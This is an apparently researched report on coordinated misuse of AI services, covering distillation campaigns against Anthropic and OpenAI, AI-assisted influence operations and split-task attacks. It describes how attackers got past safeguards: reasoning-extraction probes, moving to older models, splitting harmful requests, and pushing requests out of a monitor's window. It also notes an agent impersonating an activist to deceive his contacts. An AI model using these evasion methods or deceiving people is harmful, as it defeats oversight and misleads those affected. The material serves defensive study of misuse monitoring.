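The totals also include requests that nobody wrote for distillation. Over ten days, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers Claude's answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. It saved at least some of these exchanges for training. Anthropic says DeepSeek also secretly forwarded customers' requests.

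Forwarded requests are hard to recognize as distillation because real people wrote them for their own purposes. Distillation from bought transcripts is even harder to detect because the buyer doesn't have to send Claude the requests itself. Anthropic can only look for the intermediary that logged and sold the conversations. SenseTime, another Chinese company, trained partly on transcripts sold this way.

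MiniMax set up a proxy service through a shell company. The service offered models from Anthropic and OpenAI but none from China, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to harvest the conversations. That seems likely, although reselling access can also be a business by itself.

The attackers experimented before choosing their methods. One lab sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different way to extract reasoning that Claude doesn't show users. The vast majority failed, and the lab used the methods that worked in a larger campaign.

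Bans and stronger safeguards often moved the activity elsewhere. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly switched to a second pool. Zhipu, known outside China as Z.ai, gave up on collecting cybersecurity answers from Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, because the model's safeguards interfered. Zhipu's staff then moved to an older Claude model and to a rival American company's model, which they thought had weaker safeguards.

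### OpenAI's July campaign

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on September 30, describes an operation to obtain "protected reasoning," the internal record of how a model works through a task. OpenAI withholds this record from users, partly because it could help competitors reproduce the model's abilities. The operators didn't break into a database or get direct access to stored conversations.

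*OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI first saw a low level of activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25, it found about 16,000 requests from some 4,000 users that fit the same extraction pattern. By July 28, when OpenAI says it had fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000.

OpenAI attributes only a "core cluster" of this activity to people working on behalf of Moonshot, and says it's unclear whether all of it was related. The 15,000 users therefore shouldn't be treated as the size of Moonshot's operation. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, so some of the 15,000 may have found or copied the method without any connection to Moonshot.

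OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the flaw. The fix also worked against accounts that nobody had identified, as did replacing the keys that Storm-2139 had stolen. But such a fix only stops campaigns that depend on a flaw. It can't stop a campaign that collects good answers to coding questions, because those answers are what the developer sells.

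### How little each account has to do

These campaigns are hard to stop one account at a time because the average account makes only a small share of the requests. The February figures work out to about 670 exchanges per account (16,000,000 / 24,000), and OpenAI's figures for July 24 and 25 to only about 4 requests per user.

A rate limit applies to a period of time, so the daily figures are more useful where the companies published enough to calculate them:

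| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Days | Per account per day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba, at its peak | 3,500 | 3 million | 1 | about 860 |
| Zhipu, June | 273 | 770,609 | 10 | about 280 |
| Xiaomi, March and April | 1,500 | 400,000 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | 5,380 | 300,000 | 10 | about 6 |
| OpenAI's case, July 24 and 25 | 4,000 | 16,000 | 2 | about 2 |

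Anthropic didn't publish the length of the February campaigns. If they lasted a month, each account made about 22 requests a day.

A request limit for ordinary customers has to allow programmers to use coding tools that call the model hundreds of times in an afternoon. If a provider allowed 500 requests per account per day, only Alibaba's campaign, of those in the table, would exceed the limit on average, and it could have kept up its peak rate by using 6,000 accounts instead of 3,500. Under the same limit, the 24,000 accounts from February could have collected all 16 million exchanges in less than a day and a half.

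A limit of 10 requests a day would extend that to 67 days, but it would also make the service useless to many paying customers. It still wouldn't affect the average user in OpenAI's case. The value of a rate limit therefore depends mostly on how much another account costs the attacker.

Activity per account varied a lot around these averages. Moonshot made its 3.4 million exchanges in the February case through "hundreds" of accounts. If that means fewer than 1,000, each made more than 3,400 on average, at least five times the overall figure. A limit might have caught some of those accounts, depending on how many days they were active. The low figure in OpenAI's case counts only requests that fit the extraction pattern, and the same users may have made many others.

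Looking at total volume wouldn't have helped much in OpenAI's case either, because 16,000 extra requests over two days are far too few to stand out on a service the size of ChatGPT. OpenAI could find them only because they resembled each other.

### The signals that revealed the campaigns

Accounts that each look ordinary may share traits that separate customers rarely share. In DeepSeek's traffic, Anthropic found identical usage patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek was load balancing, or spreading requests across accounts so that more get through and none attracts attention. But spreading requests evenly creates its own pattern, because unrelated customers don't speed up and slow down together.

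Hine and colleagues used a similar method on YouTube raids, but they needed a forum thread to compare the comments with. A provider has the advantage of being able to compare its accounts with each other.

Attackers can remove some of the links between accounts. Alibaba's first pool of accounts used virtual payment cards, disposable email addresses, and residential proxies, which make requests appear to come from ordinary homes. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognize as a single operation.

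The content of the requests is probably harder to disguise. A company training a model needs many examples of the same kind of task, so its prompts tend to be similar. Anthropic saw variations of the data analyst prompt tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. If 300 accounts send 30,000 of these prompts, each sends only 100 on average, and the repetition becomes obvious only when someone looks at the accounts together.

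Repetition alone isn't enough to identify a distillation campaign. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) points out that large business customers can produce some of the same signals. A law firm that uses one template to summarize 50,000 contracts would also send many nearly identical prompts, but normally under its own name. The same template coming from hundreds of supposedly unrelated customers is much more suspicious.

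Working out who is behind a group of accounts takes further evidence. Anthropic says that request metadata (information attached to a request besides the prompt) matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it compared the campaign's timing with the company's public product plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

Shared payments and network addresses are weaker evidence of who is responsible because they may identify only the proxy service. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. In a separate case in the September report, an account that Anthropic was investigating over virus research turned out to be a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A provider that treats all requests from such an account as one person's work could blame the wrong customer.

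Anthropic now tries to attribute proxy accounts to an organization instead of banning them one by one. This makes sense when an operator can replace a banned account within hours. But it also means leaving some accounts active during the investigation, so the operator can keep collecting answers.

### The US agencies' advisory

On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through millions of requests to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models. They said the first campaign, by DeepSeek, began in late 2024 or earlier.

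The agencies describe much the same methods as Anthropic does, including proxy services and automatic switching to another route when a provider blocks one. They also accuse the companies of saving money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk, according to the Associated Press (2026). Their list of warning signs includes an unusual ratio of usage to subscriptions. They also warn of single accounts used from many network addresses, so counting accounts can underestimate the size of an operation as well as exaggerate it.

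Anthropic's September report names five of the six companies, all but StepFun. It also names Xiaomi and SenseTime, which the agencies leave out. The two lists are compatible because the agencies looked at attacks on several American companies, while Anthropic looked mainly at attacks on itself.

The agencies claim more broadly that distillation is the core of how these companies build models. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* highlights their claim that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training figure leaves out the cost of data it got through distillation. If so, the figure would understate the cost of building such a model independently, but the omission wouldn't show how much of the model's ability came from distillation.

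The agencies are more cautious about Beijing's role. They say the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns, but they don't say it directed them.

One recommendation is that providers secretly give suspected distillers subtly worse answers. This could spoil the training data, and an operator who doesn't notice has no reason to switch accounts. The Next Web objects that every false positive would be an ordinary customer getting worse answers without knowing it. This is a serious objection, because a banned customer can at least complain. Proxy services make the problem worse by mixing other people's requests with the distillers'.

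### How far to trust the accusations

The companies making the accusations hold most of the evidence. Anthropic can count exchanges directly, but it has to judge which accounts belong together and who controls them, and outsiders can't check those judgments. OpenAI has published even less. Johnson found no technical evidence in OpenAI's post for the attribution to Moonshot, and OpenAI told him it was withholding further information "for security reasons."

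The accusers also have interests at stake. Anthropic supports restrictions on exports of advanced chips to China. In its February post, it argued that rapid progress by Chinese labs doesn't show that the restrictions are failing, because the progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It published no measurement of that part. Anthropic was also planning to go public when it released its September report, according to WDBO. OpenAI had sent Congress a memo accusing DeepSeek of copying American models. The Decoder noted the irony of AI companies complaining about data theft.

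Several companies and three government agencies describe similar methods, which lends the accusations some support. However, the agencies may have relied partly on information from the companies, so these accounts may not be fully independent. The existence of large, coordinated account networks seems well supported. The exact totals and the shares attributed to each lab are less certain, and the effect on the labs' models is the least certain.

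Chinese officials reject the accusations. After the White House made a similar charge in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander," PC Gamer reported. Embassy spokesman Liu Chang described the September advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique.

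Anthropic and the agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique. They object to the fake accounts, the stolen cards and the evasion of bans, which the ministry's point about distillation doesn't address. None of the six companies named in the advisory responded to requests for comment, according to The Next Web.

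## Influence operations: from the Internet Research Agency to ChatGPT account clusters

Influence operations are coordinated attempts to sway opinion by people who hide who they are. Unlike distillation campaigns, which run thousands of accounts on the AI service itself, they run most of their accounts on social media, so the AI company may see only one or two users. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a single ChatGPT account whose user reported on the work of hundreds of staff using thousands of fake accounts.

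People ran influence operations long before AI could write a convincing post. The best-documented example is the Internet Research Agency, a company in St. Petersburg that paid people to pose as Americans online. Its records show how much labor this took, which helps in judging what AI has changed.

### A troll farm with shifts and quotas

According to a US indictment from February 2018, the Internet Research Agency employed hundreds of people and had departments for graphics, data analysis, search-engine optimization, IT and finance. A department called the "translator project" targeted Americans and had more than 80 employees by July 2016. By September 2016, the wider program, which also targeted Russians, had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million.

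Internet Research Agency staff worked day and night shifts so their posts would appear at plausible hours in American time zones, and they had a list of US holidays. They posted as invented people with their own names and political views. Managers tracked likes, comments and reposts, and criticized weak work. One reviewer complained that Secured Borders, a Facebook group run by the agency, had too few posts attacking Hillary Clinton.

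Leaked documents that BuzzFeed News reported on in 2014 required each Internet Research Agency employee to leave 50 comments on news articles, post at least three times on each of six Facebook accounts, and write 50 tweets from ten Twitter accounts every day. That is at least 118 items a day per person, or about 9,400 for 80 people.

Researchers working for the Senate Intelligence Committee counted 10.4 million tweets from 3,841 of the Internet Research Agency's accounts, along with 116,000 Instagram posts and 61,500 Facebook posts. The committee concluded in 2019 that the agency had targeted Black Americans more than any other group.

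The agency was a more dependable crowd than the ones on 4chan, because its managers could simply assign the work.

### Who saw the tweets

All this output may have changed few minds. Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023), in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter*, studied nearly 1,500 Americans who had shared their Twitter account names. The pollster YouGov surveyed them in April and October 2016 and again just after the election, according to New York University's *Exposure to Russian Twitter campaigns in 2016 presidential race largely limited to strongly partisan Republicans* (2023). The researchers identified which Russian tweets could have appeared in each person's feed, then checked whether people with more exposure had changed their views or voted differently.

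About 15 people, or 1% of the respondents, accounted for 70% of the exposure to the tweets, and strong Republicans saw far more of them than other respondents did. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about 4 posts a day from Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians.

Eady and colleagues found no measurable change in attitudes or voting behavior from exposure to Russian tweets. Exposure was concentrated among people who already had firm views, which helps explain the result.

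The same concentration also limits the study, because a survey of this size could easily miss a modest effect on the 15 people who account for most of the exposure. Exposure was not randomly assigned, and the study covers only Twitter, although the agency was also active on Facebook and Instagram. The study is good evidence against a large effect on the average Twitter user, but much weaker evidence about other platforms or small groups. The researchers' center notes that the campaign may still have had other consequences, such as damaging trust in the election once people learned about it.

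### Finding accounts that act alike

Investigators can look for a troll farm by comparing accounts with each other, much as Anthropic did to find distillation campaigns. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues describe a general method in *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (2021).

The investigator first lists what each account does, such as the links it posts, the images it uses or the messages it reposts. The investigator then scores the similarity of every pair of accounts and discards the weak connections. Accounts that are still connected form a cluster.

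Suppose four accounts post these links:

| Account | Links posted |
| --- | --- |
| A | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B | 1, 2, 3, 5 |
| C | 2, 3, 5, 6 |
| D | 3, 7, 8, 9 |

The Jaccard index, which Hine and colleagues used to compare the commenters on pairs of videos, also works here. A and B share three of their five distinct links, so their similarity is 3/5, or 0.6. B and C also score 0.6. A and C score 2/6, or 0.33, and D scores 1/7, or 0.14, with each of the others. If the investigator keeps connections of 0.5 or more, D is left out and A, B and C form a cluster, in which A and C are connected only through B.

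All four accounts posted link 3, perhaps because it was the day's biggest news story. Investigators often give such popular items less weight. Ignoring link 3 completely would lower the A–B and B–C scores to 0.5 and D's scores to zero. The cluster would remain intact, and D would look even less suspicious.

The result depends on the cutoff. In the original example, a cutoff of 0.65 would produce no cluster, and a cutoff of 0.1 would put all four accounts in one. An innocent fan club could also form a cluster.

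OpenAI used similar reasoning on a smaller scale in *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). It suspected that two groups of X accounts belonged to the same operation, partly because accounts from both had quoted the same stranger's tweet within a few hours. All the accounts quoting that tweet were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. Operations often create such links by amplifying their own posts. In an earlier Chinese case in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, posts often drew replies or reposts only from the network's own accounts.

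AI makes wording a less reliable clue to coordination, because a model can phrase one message in hundreds of ways. A French advertising agency that Anthropic investigated used Claude to rewrite the same news stories from opposite political positions for different audiences. But its roughly 70 fake news sites shared one hosting setup, and on September 11, 2025, they published almost identical articles about a conflict in central Africa within three minutes of each other. One operator with a language model can vary text more easily than timing or infrastructure.

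### Hundreds of operators and one ChatGPT account

The ChatGPT account that revealed an operation with hundreds of staff belonged to someone OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025, the user asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without its help.

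Other reports described what the user called "cyber special operations." One mentioned 300 operators in the user's province, and others referred to similar teams elsewhere. The operators ran Chinese AI models on their own machines and used more than 100 tactics, from mass posting to impersonating US immigration officials.

Most of the posts got little attention. By the user's own count, one unit made more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, and fewer than 150 got over 300 shares or comments. In the campaign against Takaichi, the most-viewed meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108 views.

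Harassment can do damage without a large audience. The user claimed that operators had provoked a dissident, Hui Bo, into arguing and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies so that X's automated systems would restrict his account. X did restrict the account, but OpenAI couldn't confirm that the complaints were the cause. If the claim is true, the operators used their numbers to turn X's safeguards against someone X should have protected. A threat model for automated moderation should therefore include false reports from many accounts.

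### Reports, translation and routine writing

The June 2026 report describes two more clusters of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI thinks the operators of the first worked for a private company with provincial government clients. They generated comments and images blaming data centers for higher electricity bills. They also used ChatGPT to write code to automate logins, format data for spreadsheets and polish work reports. One of these work reports discussed backup accounts and ways to avoid looking coordinated. The operators of the second cluster generated comments and cartoons about US tariffs and technology policy.

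OpenAI had a stake in both cases. It depends on data centers, and X accounts connected to the second cluster falsely claimed that hackers had obtained ChatGPT users' data. But OpenAI reported that neither campaign had gained much real engagement, so it is less likely to have exaggerated the threat.

In August, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) exposed a campaign to promote the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community in Israel. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for social media posts that linked to the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the site credited to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some with false authors.

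The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, has confirmed part of this. Its article *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* reports that the institute listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of it. The institute insists that it is a legitimate think tank. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the institute's argument that other people's use of its publications doesn't prove cooperation or funding. That is a fair point about the posts, but it doesn't explain the false bylines. OpenAI couldn't determine how the Russian operators were related to several people in Israel who may have represented the institute.

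On October 8, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an operation that the company named "Dark Clark." Russian operators used the invented persona Mia Clark to run a research center that ostensibly studied relations between India and Latin America. They hired local researchers, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* (Lautman, 2026) reports that the center published more than 60 articles, many of them original research.

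The operators also claimed to have impersonated education officials in Peru and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. Matching stories appeared in the Peruvian and Polish press, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded.

The operators used ChatGPT mainly to help write reports for an unknown superior. OpenAI mostly didn't see them create campaign material with it, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

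Reports to superiors are useful evidence, but the people who write them want to look successful. The Dark Clark operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Such reports are probably more reliable on how an operation divided its work than on what it achieved.

Anthropic also found that a Russian operator behind a radio station in the Central African Republic used Claude to manage its staff. The operator had Claude draft employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, score the staff's articles, and recommend whom to keep and whom to fire. The Internet Research Agency's managers had done such reviews themselves.

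Posting quotas are also still in use. OpenAI reported that a ChatGPT user in Pakistan shared instructions for each fake account to post 20 times a day in a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina.

### The Breakout Scale

Ben Nimmo, an investigator who later joined OpenAI, devised the Breakout Scale in 2020 to compare influence operations by how far their content spreads. It has six categories:

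| Category | How far the content spreads |
| --- | --- |
| One | One community on one platform |
| Two | Several platforms without reaching new communities, or several communities on one platform |
| Three | Several communities on several platforms |
| Four | Mainstream media |
| Five | Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people amplify it |
| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or carries a call for violence |

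OpenAI rated Dark Clark Category Five, the highest rating it had yet given an operation it disrupted, possibly because of a Polish politician's response. Anthropic's September report described nine influence operations and rated eight of them: one as Category One, three as Category Two, three as Category Three and one as Category Four.

| Operation | Main uses of the AI model | Rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
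| Tariffs and technology, China | Comments, cartoons, work reports | One |
| Political campaign, Kenya | Batches of 50 tweets | One |
| French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 fake news sites | Two |
| Election platform, Malaysia | Software to run about 1,000 fake accounts | Two |
| Burke Institute, Russia | Promotional posts | Low Three |
| Rybar network, Russia | Posts and comments in several languages | High Three |
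| Fake news, Bangladesh | Headlines, stories and image prompts | Three |
| Alleged cult leader, Argentina | Articles and comments | Low Four |
| Radio station, Central African Republic | Scripts, posts, staff management | Four |
| False bylines, Iran | Editing articles, pitches to editors | Four for articles, Two for comments |
| Dark Clark, Russia | Reports to superiors | Five |

A higher rating doesn't necessarily mean a larger audience. The Argentine campaign's Facebook posts typically got fewer than ten reactions, but OpenAI rated it Category Four because regional news sites ran some of its articles. The Rybar network has about 1.4 million subscribers on its main Russian-language Telegram channel alone, but OpenAI rated it Category Three because it didn't see mainstream news outlets pick up the network's content.

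Applying the categories also takes judgment. Anthropic gave a Four to the operation that used the Central African radio station, which a Russian mercenary group had reportedly created, partly because local news outlets carried the content. It gave a Two to an Iranian opposition group's operation that used the group's own television and radio stations. Both operations had broadcast audiences, and the difference seems to depend on whether a station belongs to the operation or counts as outside media.

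None of the categories measures persuasion. An operation could reach Category Five because a politician denied its story, even if the denial convinced most people who heard it that the story was false.

NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that operations that planted stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake social media accounts. This is partly true by definition if reach means the Breakout rating, since appearing in mainstream media earns a Four. But the Iranian operation offers some independent support. It placed almost 100 articles under seven invented names, and one outlet that published them had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, while few people viewed or liked the operation's social media comments.

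### What one AI company sees

An AI company can catch an operation earlier than a social media platform can, because people often plan and write before they post. But Anthropic says it can no longer observe an operation directly once it goes live. After that, it relies on public posts, other companies and outside researchers.

Operators also divide their work among several models. A Russian operator who wrote articles about Africa with ChatGPT apparently made images with Google's Gemini. Someone in rural Bangladesh who ran a fake news operation used Claude to write 1,500 image prompts, presumably for another company's image generator. A company that looks only at its own logs could mistake either operator for someone doing one harmless task.

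Tips from outsiders started several of the investigations. Meta alerted OpenAI to the operator writing about Africa, and OpenAI alerted Anthropic to activity in Kenya by people it had already banned. Research by the project All Eyes on Wagner led Anthropic to the Central African case. Anthropic linked that operation to Politology, a network that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group's political work. OpenAI found signs that the same network might be behind Dark Clark but couldn't determine whether it was. Lautman reports that All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology had paid for both ChatGPT and Claude.

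Request limits do little against these operators. Judged by the number of requests, someone who asks for one status report a month looks like any office worker, however many fake accounts the report describes. Refusals can still help, but the operators of the campaign against Takaichi carried on without ChatGPT. OpenAI learned most of what it knows about them from their reports, so immediately blocking every suspicious request could also deprive a company of useful evidence.

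### Could AI agents replace the human crowd?

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues argue in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* (Science, January 2026) that AI agents could soon do the work of a troll farm. They define a swarm as a group of AI-controlled personas that keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, and work across platforms with little human oversight.

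Human staff are expensive, and older bots are easy to spot because they repeat themselves. A swarm would avoid both problems, and it could try many messages and keep the ones that work. The researchers worry most about false consensus, the mistaken impression that many independent people agree. People take cues from what others around them seem to think, so a swarm wouldn't need especially good arguments if it could imitate enough of those people.

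AI has already removed much of the writing work. Under the 2014 quotas, 80 Internet Research Agency employees would have produced roughly 9,400 items a day. The Kenyan operator asked Claude for 50 tweets at a time. At that rate, one person or a short script could match the employees' daily output with fewer than 200 prompts a day.

Some of Anthropic's cases have features of a swarm. The Bangladeshi operator rotated through 29 Claude accounts and ran a program that produced headlines and fake stories in fixed batches. A second program scheduled YouTube videos, sometimes months ahead. In the Malaysian case, a company built software that made about 1,000 fake accounts look established before using them.

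Members of the Iranian opposition group shared an AI agent with long-term memory files, so one person's instructions could guide the others' work. Someone had the agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know an AI was involved. The agent was close to the persistent, adaptive persona that Schroeder and colleagues describe, but it impersonated one man whose contacts already trusted him, and the operation still had staff and a committee that approved content.

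None of these cases shows a large group of AI personas changing tactics on its own and winning over a real audience. The Bangladeshi program followed a fixed procedure. People chose the Kenyan campaign's messages before asking Claude to write the tweets. Most of the content Anthropic found drew little or no real engagement, and operations reached their widest audiences through state media outlets.

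An accidental experiment by the Rybar network helps explain why generating posts doesn't guarantee an audience. One of its operators generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and six different X accounts posted one each. The most popular got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views on an account with 827. OpenAI concludes that follower counts probably mattered more than AI authorship. That seems right, although six tweets are a very small sample and their wording also differed.

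Volume could make up for some of this. An operation would need about 2,600 tweets with 57 views each to match the views of the most popular tweet, and AI can write that many cheaply. But the operation would also need accounts that X doesn't suspend, and some of the 57 views may have come from the operation itself. Nimmo told Bond (2024) that AI helped operators produce and translate more but didn't solve their main problem, distribution. He also warned that operations can fail for years and then suddenly reach a large audience.

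Dark Clark is the strongest evidence that AI has not replaced people in influence operations. It reached further than any other operation OpenAI had disrupted, and it did so by paying researchers, impersonating officials and using real newspapers. OpenAI said that Dark Clark and the Iranian byline operation closely resembled complex operations from before AI. But AI may have helped get articles into newspapers. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI made the Iranian articles read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish them.

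These cases are a biased sample, because they come from operations that used American companies' models and got caught. Anthropic says it chose notable cases, not typical ones. A competent swarm might run a model on its own computers, where no AI company could see it, as the Chinese operators reportedly did for much of their work. Social media platforms would have a better chance of finding such a swarm, because its personas would still have to promote the same targets. Accounts that keep doing so together may form a cluster even if each persona writes differently and no two posts share a sentence.

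## Harmful tasks split across many harmless-looking requests

A split task is a harmful task that someone has divided into requests that each look harmless. Researchers also call this a "decomposition" or "mosaic" attack. One person can send all the requests, or a group can send them from different accounts. The requests may have nothing obvious in common, unlike the fake accounts in an influence operation, which have to promote the same targets and so give investigators a rough idea of what to look for.

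A man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had first asked ChatGPT several separate questions, including whether fireworks were legal in Arizona (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025, *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*). Later that year, Anthropic reported that attackers had used its coding agent against about thirty targets by giving it "small, seemingly innocent" tasks. Anthropic uncovered the operation by combining evidence from separate sessions.

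### How harmless answers add up

Suppose a family is planning a surprise party for Maya, and Maya suspects it. She asks her uncle whether he's free on Saturday, her aunt whether she can borrow the big cooler, and her cousin when he's next in town. Each of them can answer truthfully without mentioning a party. But if her uncle is busy on Saturday, the cooler is taken that day, and her cousin is driving four hours to arrive at noon, Maya can work out that the party is on Saturday.

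No single answer revealed the party. The relatives could refuse every question about Saturday, but that would annoy people who only want to arrange lunch. It would be better to compare the questions they were asked, as long as they know all three came from Maya. If she gets three friends to ask for her, the relatives have to notice that questions from different people fit together.

A company that runs an AI model has to detect harmful tasks split across many harmless-looking requests from a large number of users, most of whom have no harmful intent.

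### What an attacker gains

A dangerous-looking answer doesn't help an attacker who could have got it elsewhere. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore measured uplift, which is how much more often an attacker succeeds with a strong, safeguarded model than without it:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here T is a set of harmful tasks, r_attack is the share the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that a weaker model without safeguards completes alone. If the weak model gets 25% of four-option questions right by guessing and the attacker gets 50% right with help, the uplift is 25 percentage points.

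Most existing test questions were useless for this purpose because weak models could already answer them or strong models didn't refuse them. The researchers had GPT-4.1 rewrite questions from an older biology test into 4,800 questions that were more dangerous. They kept 4,042 on which several strong models willing to answer gave the same answer, then narrowed these to the 1,227 that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models refused. Two weaker models usually got 50 of those wrong, and these 50 became the biology benchmark.

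Splitting a task got correct answers from the seven models tested about as often as established jailbreaks did, and sometimes much more often.

The benchmark is small, so each question counts for two percentage points. The answer key was based on agreement among models, so a few of the "correct" answers may be wrong. Choosing questions that weak models fail is a reasonable way to find where a strong model helps, but the uplift on dangerous biology questions in general is probably lower. Uplift was also lower on a companion set of cybersecurity questions.

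### What a filter can see

The researchers then tested whether a filter could recognize the pieces of a split task. The harmful pieces came from the benchmark's refused questions, and the harmless ones came from splitting ordinary biology questions that the same models answer freely. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Detector | Jailbreak prompts | Split tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
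| Standard filter, one request at a time | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Same filter, trained on examples of the attack | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Trained filter that also reads the user's most suspicious requests | not reported | 0.79 |
| Larger model without that list | not reported | 0.71 |
| Larger model with that list | not reported | 0.86 |

The standard filter was barely better than guessing on split tasks. Training helped, but those conditions favored the defender, who had examples of exactly the attack that followed. The list of earlier requests helped the larger model much more than the small one, probably because using the list requires working out how the requests fit together, which the larger model does better.

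How well the monitor works depends heavily on which earlier requests it keeps. The simplest approach is to reread a user's latest requests, up to some limit. This worked when about half of them were harmful, but an attacker could defeat it by sending enough harmless requests to push the harmful ones out. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues instead kept up to 30 of each user's most suspicious requests, however old they were.

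Harmless requests still made the harmful ones harder to find, probably because the AUC for single requests was 0.76. A random harmless request therefore looks more suspicious than a random harmful one 24% of the time. If a user sends 20 of each, about 5 harmless requests rank above the average harmful one, and a list of the 30 most suspicious requests will include most of the harmful ones. With 380 harmless requests instead of 20, about 91 rank above the average harmful one, and many of the 20 harmful requests will probably not make the list.

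Monitors have done better when they can read a whole conversation, including the model's actions. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitor setups on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents at work in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached an AUC of 0.95 on split tasks. This isn't directly comparable with 0.86, because the transcripts were different and a language model wrote much of their text.

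AUC also doesn't measure when the alarm goes off. Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor credit only if its first alarm came after the agent had committed to something harmful and before it had finished the job. In one example, the agent sent off the stolen data at message 68, so an alarm at message 71 would have been too late, while an alarm at message 1 would have had no basis. Every monitor did poorly on split tasks by this stricter measure. In each test, all the requests came from one conversation, so no monitor had to connect requests from different users.

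### Why no fixed window is enough

Attackers pushed harmful requests out of the simple monitor's memory by sending harmless ones. A longer memory would make this harder, but La Malfa and colleagues proved that no fixed length solves the problem in general.

They consider a conversation of N requests and a monitor that sees only the most recent h, where h is smaller than N. The monitor either answers or refuses each request. For every such h, there are situations in which the monitor can't achieve both

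P(failure) = 0 and E(usefulness) > 0

where P(failure) is the probability that a malicious user completes the harm and E(usefulness) is the average value that an innocent user gets.

The proof compares two conversations that differ only in their first request:

g, x₂, x₃, …, x_N (malicious)

g′, x₂, x₃, …, x_N (innocent)

In the malicious conversation, answering the last request, x_N, completes something harmful because of what the user got from g. In the innocent conversation, x_N is the only request whose answer the user needs. The first request has dropped out of the window by the time x_N arrives, so the monitor receives identical requests in both cases and has to answer with the same probability, p.

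The malicious user then succeeds with probability p. To prevent every failure, the monitor has to set p to 0, which means it also refuses the innocent user every time. If it instead answers 90% of the time to keep innocent users reasonably happy, the malicious user succeeds 90% of the time.

The theorem shows that such pairs of conversations can exist, but not that they are common. A monitor with a long window could still stop most real attacks, and a provider might reasonably accept a few failures when the harm is minor. The result is more worrying for harms where even one failure is unacceptable, because an attacker who knows the window's length can wait until earlier requests fall outside it.

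### What perfect memory costs

A monitor can avoid the theorem's limitation without storing the whole conversation. La Malfa and colleagues describe a "watchman," a running record that the monitor updates after each request. This works if the record always distinguishes histories in which answering is safe from those in which it isn't, and if innocent users never need an answer that would be unsafe to give.

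Suppose a harm has m pieces and becomes possible once a user has all of them. The monitor's record then needs at least 2^m different states, one for each subset of the pieces the user might already have. If two different subsets shared a state, an attacker could ask for exactly the pieces missing from one of them. That would complete the harm in one history but not in the other, and the monitor couldn't distinguish the two.

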